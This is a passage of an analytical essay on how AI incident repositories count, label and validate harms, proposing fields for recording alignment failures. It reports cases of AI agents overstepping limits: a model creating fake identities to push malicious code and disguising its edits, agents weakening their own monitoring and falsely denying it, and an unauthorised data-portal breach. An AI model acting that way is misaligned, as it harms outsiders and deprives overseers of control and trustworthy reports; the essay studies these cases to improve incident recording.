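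N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the two catches and *m* is the number of animals in both. If one repository had 100 incidents of some kind, another had 80, and 40 appeared in both, the estimated total would be 200. Together the two lists contain 140 incidents, so both would have missed about 60.

The formula requires independent lists, but AI repositories draw on much of the same news. If shared sources raised the overlap from 40 to 70, the estimate would fall to 114 and leave out nearly all the missing incidents. Some overlap also comes from one repository submitting incidents to another. Agarwal and Nene list AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 AIID incidents.

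Aviation researchers met the same obstacle with *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a merged collection of accident records. They planned to estimate how many accidents it had missed by using capture-recapture with two global accident lists. They dropped the plan because the collection already contained both lists, so they would have been comparing it with part of itself. More complex models can allow for some dependence between separate lists, but not when one source contains the other.

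A better pair for AI might be a repository and a set of hospital or consumer-complaint records that no journalist had seen. Even then, both would miss harms that nobody noticed. The method may suit AI agents better, since several systems can log the same action. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) adapts the method to agents and sets out six conditions for using it with incomplete logs.

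Another option is to calculate how strong the bias would have to be to overturn a finding. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests using the E-value, which is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) for an observed risk ratio RR. If highly automated systems appear to cause harm twice as often as others, the E-value is 3.4. To explain the whole difference, a hidden factor such as press interest would have to be associated with both automation and recorded harm, each by a risk ratio of at least 3.4. The E-value can show that a result is fragile, but it cannot recover the missing incidents. To capture more of them, the paper recommends that companies log the failures they catch before any harm occurs.

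### When a biased record sets a lower bound

Defenders of the repositories can reply that a biased record is still useful because it sets a minimum for the true number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues use incident counts this way. They argue that even a repository with some double counting probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, because so many AI harms go unreported.

A count of verified, distinct incidents gives a useful minimum, even if other incidents went unreported. Mengesha and colleagues cite an American Civil Liberties Union list of 10 wrongful arrests in the United States through 2024 that followed facial-recognition errors. Those cases are enough to disprove any claim that such arrests never happen.

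The number of entries can't be treated as a minimum when the entries are not separate harms of the kind being counted. The OECD monitor's 77 matches on self-harm came from three cases, so 77 would be a false minimum for the number of people hurt. The AIID also accepts allegations, some of which may be untrue, and its matches included three safety tests in which no user was at risk.

Composite stories also cause problems when software tries to count the harms in each record. For the AIID's 12 matches from 2025, the software produced a total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on a survey of chatbot characters. The range is still far below the estimate of 4 million undesired responses, but it can't be used as a lower bound because it is extrapolated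 from two articles.

Reliable minimum counts for two years also do not establish a trend. If there were at least two cases in 2024 and at least six in 2025, the true number could still have fallen from 500 to 300. The AIID's rising totals, published in TIME, have the same weakness. They show that people reported more alleged AI harm each year, which is a good reason to investigate, but not whether AI systems became more dangerous to use.

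## Who assigns the labels and how far they agree

The eightfold rise in malicious use that TIME reported depends on how incidents were labelled as well as how many were counted. A language model classified each incident as either misuse of AI or a system failure. Another labeller might have classified some incidents differently and found a larger or smaller rise.

### What each labeller can see

| Labeller | What they can see | What they are likely to miss |
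|---|---|---|
| Volunteer editors | Submitted reports and whatever else they find | Events outside their usual reading |
| Research annotators | The same reports, with written definitions and time to discuss them | Harms unfamiliar from their own lives |
| Language models | The text in their instructions | Anything the text leaves out |
| Developers | Logs, system design and internal tests | Effects outside the system, and failures that could lead to a lawsuit |
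| People harmed | What happened to them | The technical cause, and how many others it affected |

CSET's annotators worked from detailed definitions and examples. Paeth and colleagues report that these reduced the differences between annotators but could not remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds.

A language model may label an incident using very little of the evidence. By default, the tool that Mengesha and colleagues built gives the model the incident's title, its description and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. Users can add one news report, but the tool cuts it off after 4,000 characters, or roughly 650 words, so the model doesn't receive details that appear near the end of a long article, such as a description of the victim's injuries.

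Developers can see much more but rarely volunteer it. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with US company filings and found that the company involved had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). Even a candid developer may not know how a customer has adapted a model or what information a user gave it.

People who have been harmed can send reports to the AIID or AIAAIC, but editors, researchers or software normally choose the labels. The people who write the definitions have even more influence, because they decide which labels exist. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge this when they call taxonomies "political projects".

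### AIAAIC's annotation rounds

AIAAIC's working group measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Percentage agreement alone can be misleading because it doesn't account for chance. Suppose two annotators label ten incidents as "physical" or "financial" and disagree about two of them, so their raw agreement is 80%. If they used each label ten times between them, they would disagree about 53% of the time by chance, and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or 0.62. If 18 of their 20 labels were "physical", they would disagree only 19% of the time by chance, and alpha would be slightly below zero.

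The working group's trials in early 2024 ran for nine rounds and collected an average of about 26 annotations for each of the 39 incidents. Its software calculated alpha for each incident and drew a diagram of every annotator's choices, which helped the group find unclear definitions.

Abercrombie and colleagues give no alpha scores in their account of the tests and do not say which categories caused the most dispute. Judging by the published definitions, over-reliance, addiction and anxiety may be among them. The definition of "over-reliance" lists addiction and anxiety among its results, but both also appear elsewhere in the taxonomy as separate harms. An annotator reading about a teenager who cannot stop talking to a chatbot could reasonably choose any or all of the three.

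The group treats a rising alpha as a sign of progress. This is sensible if clearer definitions raise the score, but a group can also raise it by merging disputed categories. If annotators from different countries disagree about whether an image is degrading, for example, their disagreement is useful information about the harm.

### How the MIT tracker works

The language model behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker has labelled 1,600 AIID incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The tracker applies several schemes:

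- a causal taxonomy, which records whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment
- a domain taxonomy, with seven areas of risk divided into 24 subdomains, such as fraud or unfair discrimination
- a severity scale, which rates 13 categories of harm on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic"
- the risk levels of the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable

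In April 2025, Mylius, who developed the original tool, described its two steps. The model first summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned the causal and domain labels. It then rated the severity of each harm using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to mistakes. It also wrote a short reason for every label, so people could trace errors.

The newest categories on the severity scale are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Under the old scale, an AI-generated sexual image of a child would probably have counted as "toxic or malicious content", the same category as a chatbot's insults. People can now search for such cases directly. MIT has not published before-and-after counts, so it is unclear how many incidents the new categories affected. Because one incident can count in several categories, adding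 three also raises the total number of recorded harms, even if no new harm has occurred.

On the earlier ten-category scale, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* found only one incident above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. "Negligible" covers incidents with no reported harm of that type as well as those with very minor harm. The finding does not mean that AI does almost no environmental damage, because a data centre's electricity use, like the displacement of workers, may never produce an incident to rate.

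### Testing the tracker against experts

In June 2026, MIT published a pilot study of how well language models matched human experts. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten incidents, using the same instructions as the models and no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of labels, which MIT used to score eight models.

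MIT measured the two experts' agreement on severity and EU risk level with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the ratings. A 1 against a 4 therefore counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. Agreement was 0.31 on severity, which MIT calls "fair", and 0.56 on EU risk level, which it calls "moderate".

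With the original instructions, several models matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on severity, domain and cause, but four of the eight did worse than chance on EU risk level. MIT then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to study the errors and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level of agreement on all five taxonomies (counting domains and subdomains separately).

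That last result is weak evidence because MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. MIT acknowledges this and plans to set aside other human-reviewed incidents for a larger study. The sample is also so small that a model that matched the experts on eight of the ten incidents could have a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

The comparison also favours the models. MIT compared the two experts with each other, but compared each model with the labels the experts had agreed on after discussion, which probably contain fewer mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels, each expert independently chooses the right one 80% of the time, and their discussion corrects every error. The experts would initially agree with each other on 68% of incidents (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that was right 75% of the time would agree with the final labels more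 often than that, despite making more mistakes than either expert.

The experts' agreement on severity can be a low standard for a model to beat. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that most clearly beat it, yet it was the least consistent of the eight when MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents. Its consistency averaged 69% across the taxonomies, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6.

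The pilot tested the ten original harm categories, so it provides no evidence about the three new ones. On its page about the 13-category scale, MIT nevertheless describes the tool's agreement with experts as comparable to agreement between two experts, and promises an article. The tracker's home page still has a notice that a systematic validation study "has not yet been completed".

### Other comparisons of people and models

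Two other research teams have used Cohen's kappa to test language models on incident records.

| Test | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues: injuries from self-driving cars | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues: chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues: 100 incidents, several labels | Not reported | 0.92 |

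The first two rows measure whether raters agreed that an incident fully matched a question. On whether the harmful event had occurred, the model agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other for self-driving cars (0.51 against 0.80). Mengesha and colleagues call their test a "sanity-check" because only three people rated the car incidents and four the chatbot incidents. One person's chatbot labels matched the model's perfectly, and the researchers suspect that this rater may have seen the model's answers.

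Allmendinger and colleagues provide the best evidence for automated labeling, with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a larger sample. But they compared the model with only one person, so it is unclear whether two people would have agreed as closely. They also had a smaller Claude model label a tenth of the incidents. The two models agreed more about the type of risk (0.88–0.90) than about who suffered the harm (0.76–0.83). Because both models come from the same company, they may share some errors.

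Mylius's early spot checks of the MIT tool were less encouraging. The tool's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. On a five-level scale, a one-point error can remove a case from a chart that includes only "severe" and "catastrophic" incidents.

Even a low error rate can distort a count when the harm is rare. Suppose that 107 of 1,600 incidents are actually severe, and a model correctly labels 80% of them but wrongly labels 5% of the others as severe. The model's count would be about 160 severe incidents, roughly 50% too high, although 94% of its labels would be correct. Validation studies should therefore report both kinds of error for each category, so that readers can correct the counts.

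### When the news story is wrong

High agreement does not show that a label is correct. MIT's experts and models worked from the same reports, so if a journalist had misunderstood an event, both would probably have repeated the mistake, and MIT would have counted the shared error as agreement.

This problem is especially clear in the causal labels, which, according to the AI Incident Database, capture which entity "is presented as the main cause" of a risk. Of the 988 incidents with these labels, the model attributed 699 to AI and 281 to humans, and marked 416 as intentional. At least 127 incidents must therefore be labelled both intentional and caused by AI. Some of these may be frauds or fake videos in which a person intended the harm. "AI voice clone robs pensioner" and "Fraudster robs pensioner using cloned voice" describe the same crime, but a model could easily label their causes differently.

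This could also affect trends. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Misuse probably did become more common in the record, but part of the rise could come from journalists increasingly blaming fraudsters instead of the software. Researchers could test this by giving a model several outlets' stories about the same event and checking how often the label changes.

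Replacing the model with a person who reads only the news would not solve the problem, because the same stories can mislead human annotators. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* found a related difficulty with sources, so its caution applies to people as well as software.

Three language models independently classified 6,639 incidents for that analysis. Most came from security databases, whose entries read like engineering notes, but 342 came from AIAAIC and read like journalism. The analysis treats its counts for the AIAAIC categories as weaker measurements.

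### Dividing the work between software and people

The main argument for automated labelling is that it can cover more incidents. CSET's annotators had labelled 214 incidents by 2024, while the tracker now covers 1,600. Mylius told TIME that the database's lack of structure made it very hard to see trends. AIAAIC's volunteers spent hundreds of hours on their taxonomy, and Abercrombie and colleagues doubt that the volunteers can sustain this effort.

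Software also makes it practical to change a taxonomy. When MIT adds a category, it can relabel every old incident, whereas a human team might apply the category only to new ones and make that harm falsely appear to rise. MIT can also relabel every incident when it changes models. A model that gives the same answer three times may still differ from its successor, so all the labels in a trend line should come from the same model and instructions.

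The argument for human review is that people can look beyond the text. An editor can phone a hospital, find a court record or ask a victim what happened. Abercrombie and colleagues want to open AIAAIC's annotation to a wider public, which could bring in people who recognise harms researchers overlook. But the people with the time and confidence to take part may not be typical of those harmed, and someone seeking compensation has a reason to describe the harm as severe.

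These arguments support having software label incidents first and people check the labels. Reviewers could read a random sample to estimate error rates, along with every incident rated severe and any on which several models disagree. The people harmed should also be able to challenge a label. Rebecca Green, for example, could tell an editor whether the false drug claim in her medical record had affected her treatment, even if no journalist had asked her.

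## What a taxonomy needs in order to record alignment failures

Many alignment failures have no victim like Rebecca Green who could check the record. An alignment failure is an event in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions or the limits they set, for example by exceeding its authority or deceiving them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given" (AISI, 2026).

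Taxonomies that sort events by harm handle alignment failures badly. Often nobody gets hurt, because a person or a safeguard stops the system in time. Such failures are still worth recording, just as an employer would want a record of an employee forging a signature even if the bank refused the cheque. Many of the known cases began in tests, and the AIID leaves out failures that stay inside a test. Engineers most need to know how the system's actions differed from its instructions, and harm taxonomies have no field for that.

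### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In late July 2026, AISI was measuring how well seven AI models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, testers gave an agent a task in each run, such as finding a protected piece of data, and left it to work alone over many steps. They allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

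In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the scope of the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

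The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test.

It is less clear whether the model disobeyed anyone. Nobody had specifically told it to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions also led the model to conclude that it could not succeed without exceeding the intended scope, but it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)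 calls the actions unsanctioned, meaning that they went beyond the test's intended scope. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic's verdict was severe overreach and dishonesty. The case is an alignment failure because the model's conduct went against what the testers intended, even though no written rule forbade it.

### One event under five schemes

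The table shows how an annotator would probably code the attempted attack.

| Scheme | Likely code | What a reader could still see | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Hazard, perhaps a serious one | The event could have led to harm | The deception, and whether anyone had authorised the actions |
| CSET | Near miss involving tangible harm | Real people were at risk because of the AI's behaviour | The fake identities and the instructions |
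| AIAAIC | Potential property or financial damage | The kind of damage third parties might have suffered | The instructions, and what prevented the damage |
| MIT | Caused by AI; goals in conflict with human ones; negligible severity | An AI system, not a human attacker, started it | How close the attempt came to succeeding |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not a critical safety incident | Nothing, since no report is due | The whole event |

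Under the OECD's definition, the attempt is a hazard because it harmed nobody. The same label would cover a speech about superintelligent AI by the head of SoftBank. CSET's framework does better, since it has a category for near misses and requires the annotator to name who was at risk. But the annotators who apply it to the AIID look for only three intangible harms, which don't include deceiving a software maintainer.

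AIAAIC's "impersonation" label would fit only if a real person had lost control of their identity, but Mythos 5 reportedly invented the identities it used. If the maintainer had described being distressed, an annotator could add anxiety as an actual harm.

MIT's taxonomy comes closest to describing the problem, with a subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals or values. The fit is imperfect because Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal AISI had given it, and only its methods conflicted with what the testers wanted. An annotator could also defend labelling the timing as either "before deployment" or "after deployment", because iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offers the model by invitation. And because MIT rates the severity of reported harm, the attempt would probably be rated "negligible" in all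 13 categories, the same as a trivial error.

The conflicting-goals subdomain can contain at most about a fifth of the 988 AIID incidents that had MIT labels in August 2026. It ranks behind both capability failures and fraud, and fraud has 193 incidents.

SB 53's deception clause covers only a model that deceives its own developer, so it doesn't cover Mythos 5's deception of a maintainer who had no connection with Anthropic. The law's other clauses cover only events with death, injury or catastrophic damage.

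The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* groups all 19 actions, by both models, into one incident with four reports. The unsanctioned actions and alleged deception appear in its free-text summary but not in its structured fields. Those fields list software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as harmed, although, according to the summary, nobody identified any real-world harm. The database uses the same field for people who were nearly harmed, so the entry follows its rules, but a reader who counted harmed parties would be misled. The list of AI systems involved also includes GitHub and "supply chains", which are not AI systems. The record displays no CSET or MIT labels, so a count based on either taxonomy would miss the case.

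### Three shorter cases

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. A severity scale would capture only that the effects were minor. To explain why he found the incident unacceptable, a record would need to state what the agent had permission to access, when OpenAI noticed the breach and when it told the Australian government.

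Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The model was in testing, but the State Department website it used was live. A single field with the options "test" and "real use" would let an annotator record only one of these facts. It is also unclear whether the 20 forms should count as one failure or 20.

The last case might not involve an outside victim. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be a benign form of over-persistence, but had no explanation it found satisfactory. To judge that reading, an outsider would need the wording of the instruction, the change the agent made, its later denial, and an account of what the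 weakened monitoring could have let through.

### Ten fields and the reasons for them

The first field should hold the instructions the system received and the authority that came with them. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the system exceeded its limits or did what a careless person asked. A developer may need to retrain the model in the first case and rewrite the prompt in the second. The field should also show whether somebody had written a limit down or only assumed it. For example, AISI had only assumed that an agent would not target outsiders.

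A separate field should describe the action taken, including attempts that failed. In their reporting template, Sidhu and colleagues ask reporters to describe observable behaviour and avoid explaining its causes. This rule is sensible because a description such as "Submitted malicious code from an invented account" would still be accurate if investigators later changed their minds about why the agent did it.

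A taxonomy should have a separate field for false reports by the AI system, because they affect how far readers can trust the rest of the record. If an agent has falsely denied changing a monitor, investigators cannot rely on its summary of anything else it did. The field should identify who received the false information. One OpenAI agent misled the company running it, while Mythos 5 misled people outside the test, and only the OpenAI case comes close to falling under SB 53's deception clause.

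The setting needs two fields, one for the real environment and one for what people had told the system about it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other events in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In AISI's test, the internet access was deliberate. Labelling both cases "cybersecurity test" would omit this difference, which strongly affects what the models could reasonably have inferred. The entry should also list any safeguards that the testers had switched off.

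Readers also need to know who detected the event, how, and when. AISI caught Mythos 5 through general security monitoring because it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. A team that discovers a failure this indirectly has more reason to suspect that it has missed others. Anthropic found only three of the four events in its first search and came across the fourth while assembling transcripts for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so a taxonomy should allow for human reports as well as automated detection.

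Knowing what stopped an event is just as important for preventing the next one. In AISI's case it was mostly human vigilance, and the institute acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several instances. If a maintainer's suspicion prevented the damage, a busier maintainer might have let the code through. For the same reason, a record of alignment failures should include events that a built-in safeguard stopped, which the AIID's editors usually leave out.

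Alignment failures often cause no actual harm, so a record also needs the worst plausible outcome. One way to limit speculation is to ask what could have happened if only the thing that stopped the event had been different. If the maintainer had accepted the code, for example, people who used the project might have run it on their own computers. For the visa forms, the worst outcome might be wasted staff time or false entries in a government system.

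A record has to include the model's version and its tools because both change quickly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns of the July event in which six of seven models frequently carried on with the attack, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not. A record that named only "Claude" would group together models that behaved very differently, and one that left out the internet access would make it hard to see how the behaviour was possible.

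Recurrence shows whether a failure was a one-off. People reporting an incident should list other times the behaviour arose unprompted, in tests or in real use, separately from deliberate attempts to reproduce it. Besides the simulated reruns, AISI had searched around 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar conduct by the time iTnews covered the case in August.

The last field is exposure, which must count only occasions when the failure could have happened. Anthropic's searches show how much the rate depends on which transcripts count as exposure. Anthropic first found three events in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. Most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they gave the models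 no opportunity to break into an outside system. Dividing by only the 9.2 million transcripts that reached the closer second stage of the search gives a rate of about one in 2.3 million.

### How existing proposals compare

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, come closest to covering the technical fields. They want investigators to look for three kinds of cause. System factors are development choices, such as the training data. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as unclear instructions or excessive access to tools. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly.

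The July test may have involved all three. Outsiders know too little about Mythos 5's training to identify the system factors. The contextual factors included the open internet access and, in some runs, the faulty task instructions. The agent's claims that real people were part of the exercise look like an error of understanding. Ezell and colleagues stress that this category is a tool for analysis and does not imply that an agent thinks like a human.

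The table compares the ten fields with the information they would have developers report or keep, and with Sidhu and colleagues' template.

| Field | Ezell and colleagues | Sidhu and colleagues' template |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and authority | Yes, through prompts and tool permissions | Partly, through intended and actual use |
| Action taken | Yes | Yes |
| Misreporting by the system | Only by comparing its statements with logs | No |
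| Setting | Partly, through the agent's inputs and tools | Partly, through the deployment configuration |
| Who detected it and how | No | Partly, through the detection date and the reporter's role |
| What stopped it | Partly, if a logged safeguard did | Partly, through known safety measures |
| Plausible worst outcome | No | No |
| Model version and tools | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrence | No, though version numbers help link cases | No, though the accompanying monitoring guidelines cover frequency |
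| Exposure | No | No |

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence between a report, which might contain redacted logs, and fuller material that the developer keeps for investigators. This is a good compromise because complete logs can contain users' private conversations, but it works only if the logs still exist. Anthropic's default at the time of the paper was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days. A company with that policy could lose much of the evidence about an event like the Medicare breach if nobody investigated it for three months.

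The template is easier to complete, and reporters can mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Any alignment record would benefit from the same option. But the template is designed for systems already in use. It appears to require a type of harm without offering "none" as an option, so AISI would have had to choose "other" or name a harm that did not occur. It has spaces for the number of people affected, which helps with the numerator of a harm rate but not the denominator.

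Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* covers the institutions that would receive such records. It compares reporting in nine industries on seven dimensions, including who reports, whether the law requires them to, and whether they can stay anonymous. Another dimension is how far a risk has developed, from a hazard through a dangerous situation and a near miss to actual harm. This scale would separate the July attack from a speech about AI more clearly than the OECD's single category of hazard does.

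They also argue that a system meant for learning should usually be separate from one meant for holding companies to account. Few engineers will openly describe a mistake to an agency that can fine their employer for it. The ten fields might therefore need to go to two bodies, a regulator that receives the facts about serious events and one without powers of punishment that collects the rest.

### One incident, ten runs or 19 actions

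Two careful people could count AISI's test very differently.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Incidents in the AIID | 1 |
| Models that exceeded the scope | 2 |
| Runs in which this happened | 10 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 |

AISI explains that its 19 cases are not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), but those came from separate disclosures over several months. Comparing the two totals would mean comparing actions in a single test with a company's published history. If OpenAI had counted every action, as AISI did, its total could have been far higher.

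The gap is even wider for the Axios report, relayed by Marcus, that AI companies were examining tens of thousands of security incidents in September. These may have included brief events that a monitor flagged and a person dismissed. OpenAI's 19 cases and the tens of thousands could both be accurate, but readers can't check one figure against the other without knowing what each company counted as an incident.

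The unit of counting also changes which failure looks worse. Counting actions would give 20 for the visa forms and 19 for AISI's whole test, while counting incidents would give one for each. A repository could avoid this by giving each event one number and recording its runs and actions beneath it, so that readers could choose the level they needed.

Exposure must then be counted in the same unit. Mythos 5 exceeded the scope in nine of AISI's 43 runs with it, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, or 3%, and the other five models never did in 44 runs between them. These rates are more informative than the total of 19, but they don't cleanly measure how each model tends to behave. Some later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs influenced each other.

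### A flood of trivial near misses

Including failures that hurt nobody could produce more reports than anyone can read. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. AI agents may produce even more, because companies can run thousands of copies at once.

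Aviation shows that the volume alone is manageable. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. That is about 40,000 a year, the same order of magnitude as the Axios figure. The system succeeds partly because NASA, rather than the regulator, runs it, removes names from the reports and keeps the reports out of enforcement, with some exceptions. When the US railway regulator set up a similar system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. So persuading AI companies to take part may be harder than reading their reports.

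The reports would still need sorting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests adjusting the amount of documentation to the severity of the event as one way to keep costs down. A sandbox error that could not have affected anyone might need two lines, while an attempt to plant malicious code would need all ten fields. Reports would have to be sorted by the plausible worst outcome, because sorting by actual harm would put both of these at the bottom.

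*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also calls for filters that pick out informative reports, and suggests that agents could file some of these reports. Agents could record events faster than people. But an agent that had falsely denied weakening a monitor would be an unreliable source on its own conduct, so its reports would need to be checked against logs it could not change.

### Disputes about intent

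Critics can object that calling an event an alignment failure implies a claim about what the system wanted, which nobody can verify. The July case partly supports this objection. During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. It might have misunderstood its situation, or its stated reasons might have been a rationalization for the attack.

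AISI tried to separate these explanations by replaying the event in a simulation and adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking. Even with an explicit note not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues think this supports the idea of motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue. They also suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test that without details of the training.

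Investigators also disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic differ over whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. A database editor cannot settle this from news reports.

An editor can fill in all ten fields without giving a motive. The entry can record that the agent created false identities, that it described real people as simulated and that its testers had not authorised the attack. Any explanation can go in a separate, dated note that names whoever proposed it. The agent's written reasoning belongs in the record as evidence, but Ezell and colleagues warn that such text does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. In the simulated attacks, the share of runs with any explicit reasoning about real-world harm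 also varied by model, from 11% to 57%.

This reply is less complete for events inside a simulation. If a model correctly states that nothing around it is real and then misbehaves, it may be playing along with the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 made the same kind of statement about real people. A record should distinguish the two situations, which is another reason to list the real setting separately from the one the system described.

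### Selective disclosure

Companies hold most of the evidence and can decide what to publish. OpenAI has published 19 cases, but California alleges that the company admitted to 80 or more losses of control. A company that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds could appear more dangerous than a rival that doesn't search.

Better fields can make a partial disclosure easier to recognise, though they cannot force anyone to disclose. If every company had to state how many transcripts it had searched and how, readers could tell whether an empty record followed a search of 481 million transcripts or no search at all. Outside access also appears to help, since Anthropic found its fourth event while preparing files for METR. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the July test, and AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

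Laws that compel disclosure need precise wording. Wei and Heim describe US data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies relied on the exemption even when thieves had also taken the decryption key, and consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Companies could similarly argue that a duty to report "significant deception by an AI system" did not apply to them. They could less easily dispute a duty to report any unauthorised change to a monitoring system, because a log can show whether the change took place.

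### People already harmed

The remaining objection is about fairness. Editors, officials and journalists have limited time, and the hours they spend on failed attacks leave fewer for successful frauds. Critics can point to a model's 20 incomplete visa applications, which helped prompt a US federal reporting process focused on agents escaping control. That process will do little for a pensioner robbed by someone using a cloned voice.

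Counting near misses separately would help keep them from obscuring harm to victims in the statistics, but editors would still need time to record them. The AIID adds about 50 new incident numbers a month, so a few hundred laboratory near misses could occupy its editors for half a year. It would be fairer if developers and government testers, who have the logs and the staff, filled in the alignment fields and the volunteer editors concentrated on harm that the companies have less reason to look for.

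Each kind of record can also help improve the other. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive was a third party who never chose to take part in a test, just as Green never used the tool that altered her record. Several of the fields would make her case more useful to other patients. If an entry listed the transcription tool's version, the number of appointments at which doctors had used it, and any earlier false entries, another clinic could use that information to decide whether to stop using the tool.
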